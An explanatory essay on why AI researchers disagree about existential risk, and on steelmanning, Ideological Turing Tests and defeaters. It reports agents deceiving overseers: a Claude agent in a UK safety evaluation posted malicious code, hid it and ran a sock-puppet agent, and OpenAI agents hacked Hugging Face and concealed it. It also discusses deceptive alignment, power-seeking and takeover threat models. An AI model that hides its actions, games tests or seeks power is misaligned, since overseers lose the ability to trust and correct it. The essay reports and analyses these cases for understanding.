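# Why strong opponents are hard to rebut, and how to judge researchers who keep disagreeing about AI risk

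## What the researchers disagree about and why it is puzzling

AI researchers disagree about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and alignment, the problem of getting such a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Leading researchers are divided too. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for the work behind today's neural networks. Forlini (2026) points out in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried.

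Concerned researchers think there is a substantial probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, while sceptical researchers think the probability is very low. But researchers within each camp also disagree about a good deal, so it is more accurate to divide them into four positions than two.

### Four positions in 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, hold the most pessimistic position. They wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) summarize MIRI's case in *The Problem*. They argue that AI progress does not stop at human level, so a system with human-level generality probably leads quickly to superintelligence. In their view, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, and building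 one with the wrong goals would be lethal. They conclude that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is extinction. They also hold that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

Soares was later asked on a podcast whether humanity probably has less than ten years left. He answered "More than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. He compared his confidence to that of someone playing chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen. Such a player is sure how the game will end, but less sure which piece will give checkmate. Soares also said he does not think this outcome for humanity is inevitable.

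Paul Christiano is similarly alarmed, but has a different background. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He later headed the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. On 9 November 2026, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and being in charge on Earth, with people who wanted to stop them as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, and that losing self-determination would be terrible even if they did not. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues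 as fast as possible.

Christiano argues that training rewards a model for getting a high score, not for helping anyone, and that models are learning to game the grading. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his example. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code online, hid what it had done, and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to win over the human maintainer. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview published the following week, Christiano added that the leading labs have weak security, so a lab that built something dangerous and held it back might still have it stolen. In the same interview, he put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

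A larger and vaguer group thinks the risk is serious but does not know how large it is. The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the MIRI book in *Book Review*, wrote that most people in AI safety, himself included, are "uncertain and confused". Hinton's figures alone span a wide range. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that the existential threat is above 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page on their book's website, describe the higher figure as his "independent personal assessment", which suggests that the lower one takes some account of other people's views. Hinton said at the Toronto lectures that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

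The third position is that AI will behave like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building applications and adopting them, and argue that building and adopting applications takes decades because people, firms and regulators change slowly. Factory owners, for instance, got little out of electric power until they had redesigned their buildings and workforce around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station. On this view, people stay in control, and catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk.

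They have kept the position through a year of fast progress, but Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He named recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, as one way that could happen. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents had written. Narayanan also says "We're not AI skeptics", which is plainly true of their views on AI's importance. He and Kapoor count as sceptical here only in the narrow sense, and even that is partly an inference, since they decline to give probabilities.

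LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He gave his reasons in Seoul on 12 October, which 박 (2026) reported for a Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces what people already know. He also said that progress comes gradually and in many fields separately, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take charge, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is often grouped with LeCun, but his claim in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) is narrower. He argues that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but that extinction by 2030 isn't among them.

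These researchers' numbers are hard to compare because they are estimates of different things. Soares was talking about the end of humanity within ten years. Christiano gave even odds of a loss of control, which some or most people might survive, and he assumed that nobody slows down. Marcus's claim about 2030 and Hinton's estimate of 10% in 20 years could both be right. People also mix up such claims in live conversation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the host introduced Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned systems in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

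### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%. Odds carry the same information as a ratio, the probability that the claim is true against the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and a credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds:

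odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a used car has a failing gearbox. On the test drive the car makes a grinding noise. The noise occurs in 60% of cars with failing gearboxes and 15% of cars with good ones, so the likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. Multiplying the buyer's initial odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives 4 to 4, so the buyer's credence should rise to 50%. If the noise were just as common in cars with good gearboxes, the ratio would be 1 and the buyer should stay at 20%, however bad the noise was.

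Nobody has frequencies like these for superintelligence, so the credences in this dispute are judgments, and some participants doubt that such numbers mean much. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements later settled the matter. The astronomers had a sensible estimate while they waited for those measurements. So although the distinction is real, calling a risk speculative does not tell us how worried to be before the research is done.

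### Arguments, rebuttals and chains

An argument offers premises as reasons for a conclusion. The buyer argues that the gearbox is quite possibly failing, because the car grinds and cars with failing gearboxes tend to grind. A rebuttal is an argument against another argument. The seller might say that damp brake discs make the same noise and that it rained last night. If half of all cars with sound gearboxes grind after rain, the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.2, and the buyer's credence drops from 50% to about 23%. The buyer might then point out that the car has stood in a dry garage all week, which rules out damp brakes and returns the credence to 50%. A rebuttal chain is a sequence in which each argument attacks the one before it.

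The seller's reply was good while it stood, but it only brought the buyer back to roughly the 20% he started from. It gave him no reason to think the gearbox was sound. Similarly, a sceptic who rebuts an argument for AI takeover has removed a reason for alarm but has not yet given a reason for calm. The reverse is true of a concerned researcher who rebuts an argument for safety.

*AI as Normal Technology* includes a short series of arguments and replies from the dispute. An old worry is that an AI told to make paperclips would take the order literally and seize the world's resources to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has done well on lesser ones, and that such a literal-minded system would fail early. Concerned researchers answer with deceptive alignment, the possibility that a capable system might behave well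 under test and do harm once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception. Concerned researchers reply, as the essay also reports, that a superintelligence would easily defeat any such attempt. The exchange already has five steps, and there is no clear reason for it to end there.

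### Why ignorance is not an obvious explanation

Experts on AI risk confidently hold opposite views, and unfamiliarity with each other's best arguments does not explain this well. Sceptics at the AI company Mechanize chose to reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book because it comes closest to a canonical case for doom. Their reply was reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared their own view with *AI 2027* and included a section on why a middle ground is so hard to find.

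Some of them have argued face to face. In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at several AI labs and at the UK AI Security Institute, for 90 minutes. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they begin by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and each man raises a hand to show how strongly he holds each one. Irving raises his hand high for Yudkowsky's first, that aligning a superintelligence is beyond current human institutions. Kokotajlo's conversation with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was friendlier, and Patel was surprised by how much they agreed on. But Erdil put the odds of a runaway acceleration of AI research within about three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put them at over 50%.

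They have also seen the same news. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. Soares said on a podcast that the episode gave him hope, because the public could now see parts of his argument play out and there was no known lasting damage. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them.

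The researchers don't all engage equally with opposing arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their 2025 essay states a worldview and does not answer every counterargument. LeCun gives reasons in his interviews but rarely addresses the MIRI argument step by step, so a lack of engagement may explain part of his disagreement. It cannot explain Irving's or Erdil's. Reading the other side does sometimes change people's minds. In a blog post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as its authors and that the least he could do was update.

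The participants explain the stalemate in different ways. On the page about expert disagreement, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute it to an immature field whose members build machines they do not understand. They rightly concede that this does not establish their thesis. An immature field could overestimate or underestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor blame differences in worldview that evidence is unlikely to resolve. LeCun says that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", but someone with an agenda could still make sound arguments. Each explanation suits the people offering it, so an outsider has to work out the reasons for the disagreement independently.

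### What a judge of the dispute has to do

1. Fix the claim in question, and state each side's case so well that the people who hold it would accept the statement as theirs.
2. Follow the replies, and work out what it means when one side has the last word. The exchange between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* is a good one to practise on.
3. Look for the crux, the question whose answer would change someone's view of the main dispute. Experimenters have paid both camps to search for one, and have measured the gap between them.
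4. Ask how far each piece of evidence should move a person, given what that person already believed.
5. Decide whether the better arguer is, for that reason, more likely to be right.
6. Weigh the people themselves: who agrees with whom, what each stands to gain, and how their earlier forecasts turned out.
7. Settle on a credence of one's own, and on how much other people's credences should pull it.

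## Stating the other side's case: steelmanning and the Ideological Turing Test

A reader who wants to judge an argument about AI risk first has to get the argument right. People who try to be fair to an opponent may report what the opponent thinks, or they may build the best case they can for the opponent's conclusion. These can be very different arguments, and refuting one does not refute the other.

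### Where the methods come from

The principle of charity is the oldest of the methods. The philosopher Neil Wilson coined the name in 1959, and Donald Davidson later made the principle central to his account of how people understand each other. As Stevens explains in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, Davidson wanted to solve a circular problem: we can't know what a stranger's words mean without knowing what the stranger believes, and we can't know what the stranger believes without knowing what the words mean. Davidson's solution was to assume that the stranger is mostly right about the world, as we see it. In ordinary arguments, the principle has become a rule of fairness that if someone's words allow both a stronger and a weaker reading, we should take the stronger one.

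The game theorist Anatol Rapoport recommended in 1960 that people in a debate start by restating each other's positions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this into four rules in a 2013 book. He called them Rapoport's rules, although, as Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, notes, he was working from his memory of their correspondence. In paraphrase, the rules are:

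1. Restate the other person's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that they wish they had put it that way.
2. List the points on which you agree, especially if most people would not.
3. Say what you have learned from them.
4. Only then criticise.

Rapoport and Dennett both expected this to help a speaker persuade people. Younis tested part of that idea by having people read short exchanges between two speakers who recommended different charities. The second speaker restated the first one's case accurately, misstated it, or replied without restating it. In an experiment with 200 people, speakers who misstated the case scored 0.3 to 0.4 points lower for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. In another of the same size, they scored about 0.7 points lower for reasonableness. But speakers who restated the case accurately were no more trusted than those who skipped it. If audiences in the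 AI dispute react the same way, researchers have a reason to avoid caricature but little reason to write a careful summary.

A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing argument that one can build, whether or not the opponent gave it. The name is a play on the straw man, a version weakened to make it easy to refute. Younis points out that Dennett's first rule only requires a fair and clear restatement, though people sometimes treat it as an instruction to steelman. The idea is older than the word. The blogger Steven Kaas wrote in 2008 that if you want to be on the right side of disputes, it is enough to refute your opponents' arguments, but that "if you're interested in producing truth, you will fix" them.

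The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in a post for Econlib (2011). A person passes by stating an opposing view so well that its holders take them for one of their own. The name comes from Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. Paul Krugman had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think, while conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted this and suggested testing it. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then try to pass as a libertarian among five real ones.

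Caplan added that the comparison has to be between people of the same kind. Comparing a MIRI researcher's grasp of the sceptical case with a newspaper columnist's grasp of MIRI's, for instance, would be unfair. He also thought that if people can explain a position correctly and still reject it, the position is less likely to be true. That rule does not help much with AI risk because it counts against both sides. Concerned and sceptical participants in one long experiment could summarise each other's arguments and went on disagreeing.

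### Bensinger, Davis and Addison

Rob Bensinger, who also co-wrote the summary of MIRI's case, thinks people steelman far too much. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Bensinger (2022) argues that what a person believes is a factual question. Replacing that belief with a better one changes the subject, and makes it harder to understand the person and to notice their mistakes. Bensinger would rather people learn about the topic, try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests, and look for cruxes. He cares only about passing on substance, not about imitating the other side's jargon.

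He likes the word "charity" even less, because people use it to mean both being friendly and being accurate. It also makes criticism easy to dismiss, because when an objection makes a view sound absurd, the view's defender can call the objection uncharitable instead of answering it.

Bensinger quotes two people whose arguments have often been steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning often produces a weaker argument than the original. He made an exception for someone who has heard only a garbled version of an idea, such as a celebrity's account of quantum mechanics, and wants to work out what a competent person might have meant. Much of what the public hears about AI risk is garbled in this way, but reading what a competent person wrote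 is usually better than guessing what they meant.

Zack Davis thinks Bensinger has it backwards. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Davis (2024) says he is usually much more interested in understanding the world than in understanding other people's beliefs. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't mind, because he already has strong reasons to think it doesn't exist. But when someone makes a flawed criticism of his ideas, he wants to repair it in case the repaired version exposes a real weakness. Programmers routinely do this when they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass an Ideological Turing Test first, because that would make it harder for them to tell him he is wrong.

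Davis concedes that the test is a good way to check whether two people are talking past each other, and a good remedy when one of them keeps attacking straw men. He also grants that people who think they are improving an argument sometimes make it worse.

Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, argues that the person doing the steelmanning decides which version of an argument is strongest, because that person is the one trying to learn. He imagines that he doesn't much like dogs and that a friend, noticing he is sad, tells him to get one. To pass the Ideological Turing Test, he would talk about how joyful dogs are, which doesn't move him. If he instead picks out the part he finds convincing, that a dog lying next to you makes the house feel less empty, he realises he should get a cat. Addison compares a steelman to fan fiction about someone else's idea. He recommends aiming for the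 Ideological Turing Test during a conversation and steelmanning afterwards, but admits that he often only steelmans because it is easier.

Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate the methods by purpose. The Ideological Turing Test is for finding out what someone thinks and why. Steelmanning is for finding out whether there is a good reason to accept a conclusion, whoever thought of it. The principle of charity is for choosing between readings of an unclear sentence, and Rapoport's rules are for replying in a way the other person will listen to.

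Stevens argues that a fair interpreter needs both "egocentric" charity, which makes an argument look strong from the interpreter's point of view, and "emic" charity, which shows why it looks strong to the person who gave it. An interpreter who uses only egocentric charity may never come across the other person's reason, while one who uses only emic charity may understand that reason perfectly but never consider that it might be a good one. She suggests combining the two by, for example, starting with the other person's point of view and then looking for what it could mean for one's own.

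That order especially suits readers of the AI dispute. Davis concedes that people trying to improve an argument can make it worse, and the danger is greatest when they know less than the person who made it, as most readers do. These readers will do better to learn the researcher's own argument before they try to repair it, even though Davis is right that the question is ultimately about AI and only incidentally about what Yudkowsky or LeCun believes.

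Repairing an argument can also distort a reader's judgment of the researcher who made it. *Don't Feed The Trolls*, a 2014 conference paper, uses the term "iron man" for wrongly strengthening an opponent's argument. A reader who fills a hole in LeCun's or Soares's reasoning has learned something about AI, but it would be a mistake to credit LeCun or Soares with the repair.

### One argument in two versions

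Concerned researchers often argue that capable AI systems will tend to seek power. Many of them would sign something like this:

1. Companies are building AI systems that pursue goals over long periods, because such systems are useful.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and a system that someone has switched off can reach almost none. So a system that pursues goals has a reason to seek power.
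3. Today's training does not reliably remove the resulting tendency.

Therefore, capable systems will tend to seek power.

Now imagine a sceptic who thinks it is silly to expect a machine to want power. She tries to be fair, and looks for the best reason she can find to expect it anyway. She comes up with this:

1. Companies are building AI systems that pursue goals over long periods, because such systems are useful.
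2. These systems learn from text that people wrote, and people often seek power. So the systems pick up the habit.
3. Today's training does not reliably remove the resulting tendency.

Therefore, capable systems will tend to seek power.

The sceptic has swapped the premise that power helps with almost any goal for the premise that AI systems copy people. She finds her version stronger because language models plainly do imitate people. She could then refute it if a lab removed every tyrant and schemer from its training text and the new model no longer talked like one. That would be a good answer to the steelman, but the concerned researchers could accept it and keep their view. They think a system that had never read about a tyrant could still work out that it won't finish its task if someone switches it off.

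To answer the concerned researchers, she would have to dispute the link between goals and power. She could say that a system told to book a flight by noon gains nothing from taking over the airline, and that most of the work companies want from AI is like this. They would then need a reply, perhaps that companies also want systems to run whole businesses for years.

The steelman was still worth building, because it produced a decent argument that nobody else in this imaginary conversation had made, that AI might learn to seek power from its training text. This argument doesn't need the premise about long-term goals, so it applies to simpler systems that the original argument leaves out. It also has a different remedy, which is to change the training text. It might reasonably make the sceptic a little more worried about today's chatbots but no more worried about superintelligence. She only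 goes wrong if she tells people that the concerned researchers think this.

Concerned researchers can make the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people and institutions are slow to adopt inventions, which could still be true after many breakthroughs. But a researcher who feels that the best reason for calm would be an imminent stall in AI progress might read them as predicting one, and try to refute them with a list of recent breakthroughs.

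### How well people do on the test

One of the first public attempts at an Ideological Turing Test went badly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) reports that more readers found a libertarian blogger's imitation of liberal arguments unconvincing than convincing. However, the readers knew the writer was a libertarian, so they were on their guard.

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people from opposite sides of three disputes in Britain, over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each person wrote three reasons that their own side might give and three that the other side might give. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people who really held the view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons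 from their own side.

About 71% of imitations passed on veganism, 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines, and neither side of any dispute was clearly better at imitating the other. Under a stricter pass mark, which counted only ratings of "agree" or "strongly agree", the vegans' pass rate fell to 32%, while the non-vegans' stayed at 71%. The vegans' rate fell mostly because non-vegans were lukewarm about reasons for not being vegan, even when other non-vegans had written them. Some writers would surely have given themselves away if the researchers had not put every reason into the first person and deleted the insults. People who said they often read about the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, did no better than the rest.

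In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols found that American partisans were even better mimics. In 2019 they asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to their party, but told half of them to pretend they belonged to the other one. Writers earned a bonus if they convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements, with a bonus for spotting the fakes, and did no better than chance. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates. The fakes weren't perfect, since one statistical model could identify them about 70% of the time.

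*The straw man effect* (Yeomans, 2022) reports less encouraging results. Supporters and opponents of ObamaCare were not good at describing their opponents' most common arguments, even though they had a financial incentive to describe both sides' well. Politically sophisticated participants were better at describing their own side's arguments but no better at describing the other side's. If the same is true of AI, expertise doesn't guarantee that a researcher understands the opposing camp. The studies disagree, perhaps because they covered different topics or measured success differently.

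Even the encouraging results come from fairly easy tests. Most Americans have heard both parties' slogans for years, and far fewer people have heard the detailed arguments about AI. Listing reasons also takes less understanding than connecting them. A sceptic could write "AI might want to take over" and get plenty of agreement from concerned researchers without knowing why they believe it. If those researchers could question the sceptic for an hour, as in Caplan's original proposal, they would probably find this out.

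Arguing the other side's case can also change the arguer's own mind. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 students argue about issues such as abortion law, either in writing or in an online debate, and chose at random who would argue for the opposite side. On a five-point scale, students who wrote for the opposite side moved towards it by 0.9 points immediately and were still 0.7 points closer about two weeks later. Those who debated moved by 0.6 points and were still 0.5 closer. Students who wrote for their own side hardly moved. The study found no reliable sign that the most convincing performers changed their minds more.

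Chance decided which students switched sides, so their shift towards the new side is not evidence that it was right. A reader who spends a week learning to state only MIRI's case, or only the sceptics', may likewise drift towards that side whether or not it is right, so practising both is safer.

### A check to run on any summary

Critics of an argument should first check whether the person who holds it would accept their summary, and the best way to check is to show it to them. Patel did this by accident when he introduced Kokotajlo, who corrected the outcome and added a condition. A rebuttal of the introduction would have addressed Patel's version of the argument rather than Kokotajlo's.

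Most readers can't ask Soares or LeCun, but they can compare a summary with what the researcher has written or said:

- Find a passage in which the researcher asserts each premise. If there isn't one, the premise may be your own.
- Compare the strength of the claims. "Might" easily turns into "will", and dates and conditions tend to drop out. Christiano's even odds of a takeover, for example, assume that development continues as fast as possible.
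- Ask whether the researcher would still believe the conclusion if your summary's main premise turned out to be false. If so, the summary has probably missed the real reason.
- Look again at any premise that you added because the original seemed too weak to be what the researcher meant. The researcher may have meant exactly that.

If the summary fails but still seems to be a good argument, keep it and put your own name to it.

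## Why a strong opponent is hard to refute and how to follow the replies

A critic who has stated an opponent's argument correctly may still find it hard to refute, because the opponent can patch it, fall back on a different one, or give an answer they worked out years ago. People do these things in good faith, and they can do them whether they are right or wrong. Knowing how each defence works makes a long exchange easier to follow.

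### Two kinds of defeater

A defeater is a consideration that removes the support an argument gives to its conclusion. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Suppose you have seen many swans, all white, and conclude that all swans are white. Seeing a black swan would give you a rebutting defeater, and so would hearing from Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white.

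An undercutting defeater removes the support that the premises gave the conclusion, without giving any reason to think the conclusion is false. Suppose Herbert tells you that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom you trust, tells you Herbert is incompetent. Herbert could still be right by luck, but his saying so is no longer a good reason to believe it.

Undercutting and rebutting replies differ in how much they change the buyer's credence. When the seller of the used car blamed damp brakes, he undercut the grinding noise as evidence, which took the buyer most of the way back to his original 20%. Suppose the seller had instead produced a mechanic's certificate that 90% of sound gearboxes and 10% of failing ones would get. This would rebut the buyer's conclusion that the gearbox was failing. The likelihood ratio is 1/9, so the buyer's credence would drop from 50% to 10%, below where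 he started.

A critic can also deny a premise. This usually works like an undercutting defeater, since the conclusion loses its support but could still be true.

Many replies in the AI dispute undercut the other side's evidence. For example, LeCun blames the Hugging Face hack on badly designed sandboxes. If he is right, the hack is poor evidence that the agents have dangerous goals, but they might have such goals anyway. A concerned researcher could try to undercut LeCun's reply by pointing out that many of the agents hid what they had done, which a bad sandbox does not obviously explain.

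Rebuttal is also mutual, while undercutting is not. If Jones tells you it is raining and Smith tells you it isn't, each report is a reason to reject the other. Pollock thinks that if you trust them equally and know nothing else, you should not form a belief about whether it is raining. By contrast, nothing Herbert said about swans counts against Simon's remark.

### Repairing a refuted argument

Even when a critic proves that something in an argument is false, the opponent can often choose what to give up. The French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed this about experiments in the early twentieth century. To get a prediction from a theory, a physicist has to add auxiliary premises about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the added premises is false, but, as Duhem wrote, "the experiment does not designate which one should be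 changed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

One of Duhem's examples was a test by the physicist Léon Foucault, who found that light travels faster in air than in water. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied the opposite. Duhem thought physicists could still have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result, if they had thought it worth the trouble.

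The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all beliefs. Suppose you believe there are brick houses on Elm Street, but you go there and see none. You could decide that you were wrong about the houses, but you could also decide that you are on the wrong street, that you don't know what brick looks like, or that you are hallucinating. Quine thought people could keep a belief "come what may" if they changed enough of their other beliefs, though he did not think all these responses were equally sensible.

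Repairing a theory sometimes leads to a discovery. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and gave up the premise that there were only seven planets, and in 1846 other astronomers found Neptune where the calculations had put it. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what the theory predicted, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit without it. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, notes that Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan was real. The two repairs had the same form, so a critic could not have told from the logic alone which one was right.

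#### When it is reasonable to blame an auxiliary premise

Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to work out how far a failed prediction should lower someone's confidence in their core claim. Call the core claim h and the auxiliary premise a. Together they predict something that doesn't happen. If the failure tells us only that h and a are not both true, then

P(h after the failure) = P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) / (1 − P(a given h) × P(h))

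In an invented example, a researcher is 70% confident that a new model seeks power. She runs a test, and the model passes. The auxiliary premise is that the test would catch a power-seeking model.

- If she had thought there was a 20% chance that the test would catch such a model, her confidence should fall from 70% to 65%.
- If she had thought the chance was 50%, it should fall to 54%.
- If she had thought the chance was 90%, it should fall to 19%.

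"The test was too weak" is a good reply to a failed prediction if the researcher always thought the test was weak, but a bad one if they recommended the test last month. A reader can sometimes check by looking up what the researcher said about the test before the prediction failed.

The formula also implies that people who were more confident in the core claim lose less of their confidence. With a 50% test, someone who started at 90% should fall only to 82%. Gershman argues that this stubbornness need not come from wishful thinking, since Bayes' rule requires it.

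#### Good repairs and bad ones

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a way to tell when people have repaired a theory too often. He described a research programme as having a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary premises that they change whenever something goes wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*). He didn't object to these changes. He thought every theory faces known counterexamples from the start, so scientists who dropped a theory at the first refutation would have none left.

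Lakatos's *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* discusses William Prout's theory that all atoms are built from hydrogen atoms, which implies that atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. The chemist Jean Stas measured chlorine at 35.5. That result refutes the theory only if Stas's chlorine was a single pure substance. Chemists believed it was, because they had put it through every purifying procedure they had. They later learned that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37, so this auxiliary premise was wrong and Prout's idea was closer to the truth than the measurement had suggested.

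Lakatos called a series of repairs progressive if each new version predicts something that people did not already expect, and some of those predictions come true. Newton's theory did this when Edmond Halley used it to predict when and where a comet would return. A series is degenerating if the repairs only explain failures after the event, or if the new predictions keep failing. Lakatos thought Marxism had degenerated. Its followers explained why workers' living standards rose and why the revolution came first to Russia, but had predicted neither. He allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, so his test can be used to judge how a programme is doing, but not to show that it is finished.

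Both sides of the AI dispute have changed their positions in ways that can be judged like this. Deceptive alignment preserves the old worry against the objection that a literal-minded AI would fail early, but it also implies that some models will behave better when they can tell they are being tested, and researchers can look for that. Narayanan says his framework holds until there is a "discontinuity", which makes it harder to refute because a sudden leap in AI would no longer count against it. But he is also helping to measure progress towards one possible discontinuity, recursive self-improvement, so he can't use the condition to excuse every failed prediction.

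Laudan, an American philosopher of science, attributes to Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend the much gloomier view that successful theories differ from unsuccessful ones only in the talent and resources of their defenders. Lakatos did write that a brilliant and well-funded school of scholars "might succeed in pushing any fantastic programme ahead" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Imre Lakatos Quotations*). Laudan objects that such views confuse a weak claim, that people can keep any belief if they change enough others, with a strong one, that every such change is equally reasonable. The weak claim is true but not very interesting, and it doesn't imply the strong one. Laudan seems right. A clever opponent can nearly always produce a repair, but a reader can still ask how plausible it was beforehand and whether it predicts anything.

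### Cheap claims and prepared opponents

Brandolini's law is that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini came up with it in January 2013, when he had been reading a book on human irrationality and watched a talk show with Silvio Berlusconi. Williamson (2016), in *Take the time and effort to correct misinformation*, wrote that most scientists who have argued with pseudoscientists online will have experienced this.

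The law has exceptions. *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, reproduces a comment in which a reader called Kaiser points out that mathematicians take very little time to reject obviously wrong proofs of famous problems. He adds that the food researcher Brian Wansink must have spent longer producing his faulty results than his critics spent finding the errors. The blogger thought this was a good point.

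In Kaiser's examples, one clear error is enough to refute a claim, because mathematicians agree on what a proof is and statisticians agree on how to check an average. Refutation takes more work when the two sides have no agreed way to check a claim, as in most of the AI dispute. Someone can say in a few seconds that we could always switch a dangerous AI off, but a proper answer would have to discuss stolen copies, businesses that can't run without the system, and whether anyone would notice the danger in time. Someone can say just as quickly that a superintelligence would get round any safeguard, and a proper answer would have to go through the safeguards.

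Sincere and well-informed people benefit from this asymmetry as much as bullshitters do. If a debater makes nine claims in nine minutes and each takes ten minutes to answer, the answers alone would fill the 90 minutes that Yudkowsky and Irving had for their whole debate. Some debaters do this on purpose, a tactic that the anthropologist Eugenie Scott named the Gish gallop after a creationist who often used it. A written exchange is better because a listener can't tell from unanswered claims whether the opponent had no answer or no time.

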